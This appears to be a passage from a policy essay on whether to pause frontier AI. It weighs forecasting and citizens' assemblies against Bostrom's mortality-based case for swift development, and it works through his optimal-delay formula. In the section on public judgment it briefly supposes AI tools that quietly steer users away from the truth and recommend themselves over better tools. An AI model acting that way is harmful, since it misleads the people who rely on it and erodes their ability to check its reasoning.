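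An extra year or more would help forecasters and assemblies. Forecasters could build up a record on one-year questions about AI, and an assembly could meet, report and perhaps get a response. Slowing AI would also keep each forecast useful for longer, since the models it described would take longer to become obsolete. But AI forecasters would probably improve more slowly during a pause.

A legally required wait after each new frontier model would also reduce the problem of secrecy. Everyone would know that a decision was due within two or three months, and organizers could prepare questions, evidence and people beforehand. The law would have to require an announcement too, because a company could otherwise prevent this preparation by keeping the model secret until the wait was over.

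None of this makes a company listen. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for time to address emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. It doesn't mention forecasting or public deliberation, although its phrase "governance tools" could include both. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If companies choose how long to wait and whom to consult in the meantime, they will have little reason to ask for advice that could cost them money.

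### The case that delay is costly or wasted

Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people who want to delay AI forget how dangerous the present is. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from aging and disease. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a 126-day delay might result in around 20 million more deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

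Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

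Waiting can still make sense if safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the current yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. In Bostrom's basic version, the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year (r = 0.223), this gives 3.2 years. In the first year, research removes about 4 percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people die waiting, so the wait is worthwhile. By the time the risk is down to about 10%, another year would remove only 2 points, and waiting stops paying. With a starting risk of 5%, or with research that lowers a 20% risk by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

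Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study the finished system directly. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before launching it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would also let forecasters and assemblies examine evidence about a real system rather than an imagined one, but a few months is too short to earn officials' trust or set up an assembly from nothing.

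Bostrom also argues that a safety test is worth something only if decision-makers let the result affect whether they launch. This matches the formula for a tool's value, since a forecast is also worth something only if decision-makers let it affect what they do.

Bostrom's paper states most of the limits of his argument. The argument counts only people alive today, although extinction would also prevent all future generations. His earlier work showed that someone who gives those generations full weight could in theory favor very long delays for even a small reduction in risk. The paper also doesn't claim that its results support any particular policy. Its large numbers depend on the assumption that superintelligence would let people live for centuries, so anyone who doubts this should be more willing to wait.

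Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong in practice. The most relevant here is that it could come too early. If nobody has a plan for the time, people will decide that the pause achieved nothing and be less willing to pause later, when it would matter more. Research could also move to more secretive countries or into the military. Better hardware and methods could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when it ended.

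Some critics mainly fear that a pause would never end. In 2011 Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months, and within that time the government decided to phase out nuclear power altogether. Other moratoriums have been brief. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and within two years they were working under safety guidelines. Their pause had a definite purpose, to agree on rules for safe experiments. That suggests that a pause in AI should have a stated purpose and a test for ending it, though two cases can't establish a rule.

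### What AI may do to public judgment in the meantime

People's ability to decide well could get worse while they wait. The arguments so far assume that it stays the same unless new tools improve it. Bostrom mentions that AI systems just short of superintelligence might destabilize people's shared understanding of events, and treats this as a reason to keep any pause short.

Forethought describes how the damage could happen even if nobody intends it. Developers might build a powerful tool that steers users away from the truth without either group noticing. People might also trust a mediocre tool because it arrived first, and keep using it because it recommends itself over better ones. Those who rely on AI to reason for them may slowly lose the ability to check its reasoning.

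Other people will do harm on purpose. Today, a good fact-checking service needs editors with judgment and expertise, which responsible organizations tend to have more of. Once AI can do that work, the main requirement will be computing power, which propagandists can buy as easily as anyone else.

Suppose a delay raises the chance that the imaginary tool is ready from 50% to 90%, but also makes people so suspicious of AI that the chance they use it once it is ready falls from 10% to 5%. If the chance that using the tool changes the decision stays at 20%, the delay lowers the overall chance that the tool changes the decision from 1.0% to 0.9%.

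Whether a pause would help depends partly on which models do the most harm to public judgment. If models already in use are weakening it, holding back stronger ones leaves them in place, and a long pause gives the harm more time to accumulate. If the greater danger is from future models that are much more persuasive, a pause protects people while it lasts. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Forethought and Bostrom don't measure the size of either effect, so this argument isn't yet enough to decide whether to slow down.

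Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes software that would trace a claim to its origin, show how reliable a speaker has been on a subject, and add context to misleading posts anywhere on the internet. Because people tend to stay with the tools they trust first, Forethought wants trustworthy versions to arrive early and outsiders to be able to inspect them. It doubts that waiting would stop people from settling on a tool early, since they would settle on a different one instead.

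### What each side would have to show

The disagreements are partly about values, such as how much future generations count. But each position also makes factual claims that someone could test.

| Position | What its supporters would have to show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tools now | Officials who get a tool at random make better decisions than those who don't, including on questions without quick answers | Ordinary commercial products become just as good a few months later |
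| Fix the institutions first | Agencies with trained staff and a duty to respond act on advice from existing tools | Well-prepared agencies still ignore the advice |
| Slow AI down | The measure delays the whole frontier, and someone has committed to use the time | Rivals catch up, or the time passes without anyone consulting the tools |
| Avoid delay | The lives and benefits lost each month outweigh the reduction in risk | Safety work or better advice removes a lot of risk during a short pause |

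The third row needs the most new evidence, since no government has yet imposed a waiting period on frontier models. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait could provide a little. Before each wait, the company could write down what it intends to do with the new model, then consult forecasters and a group of citizens, and publish any change of plan afterward. A change might have another cause, such as a safety test that finished in the same two weeks. But after several models, outsiders would have a first estimate of how often the company uses such advice and how often the advice changes its plans.
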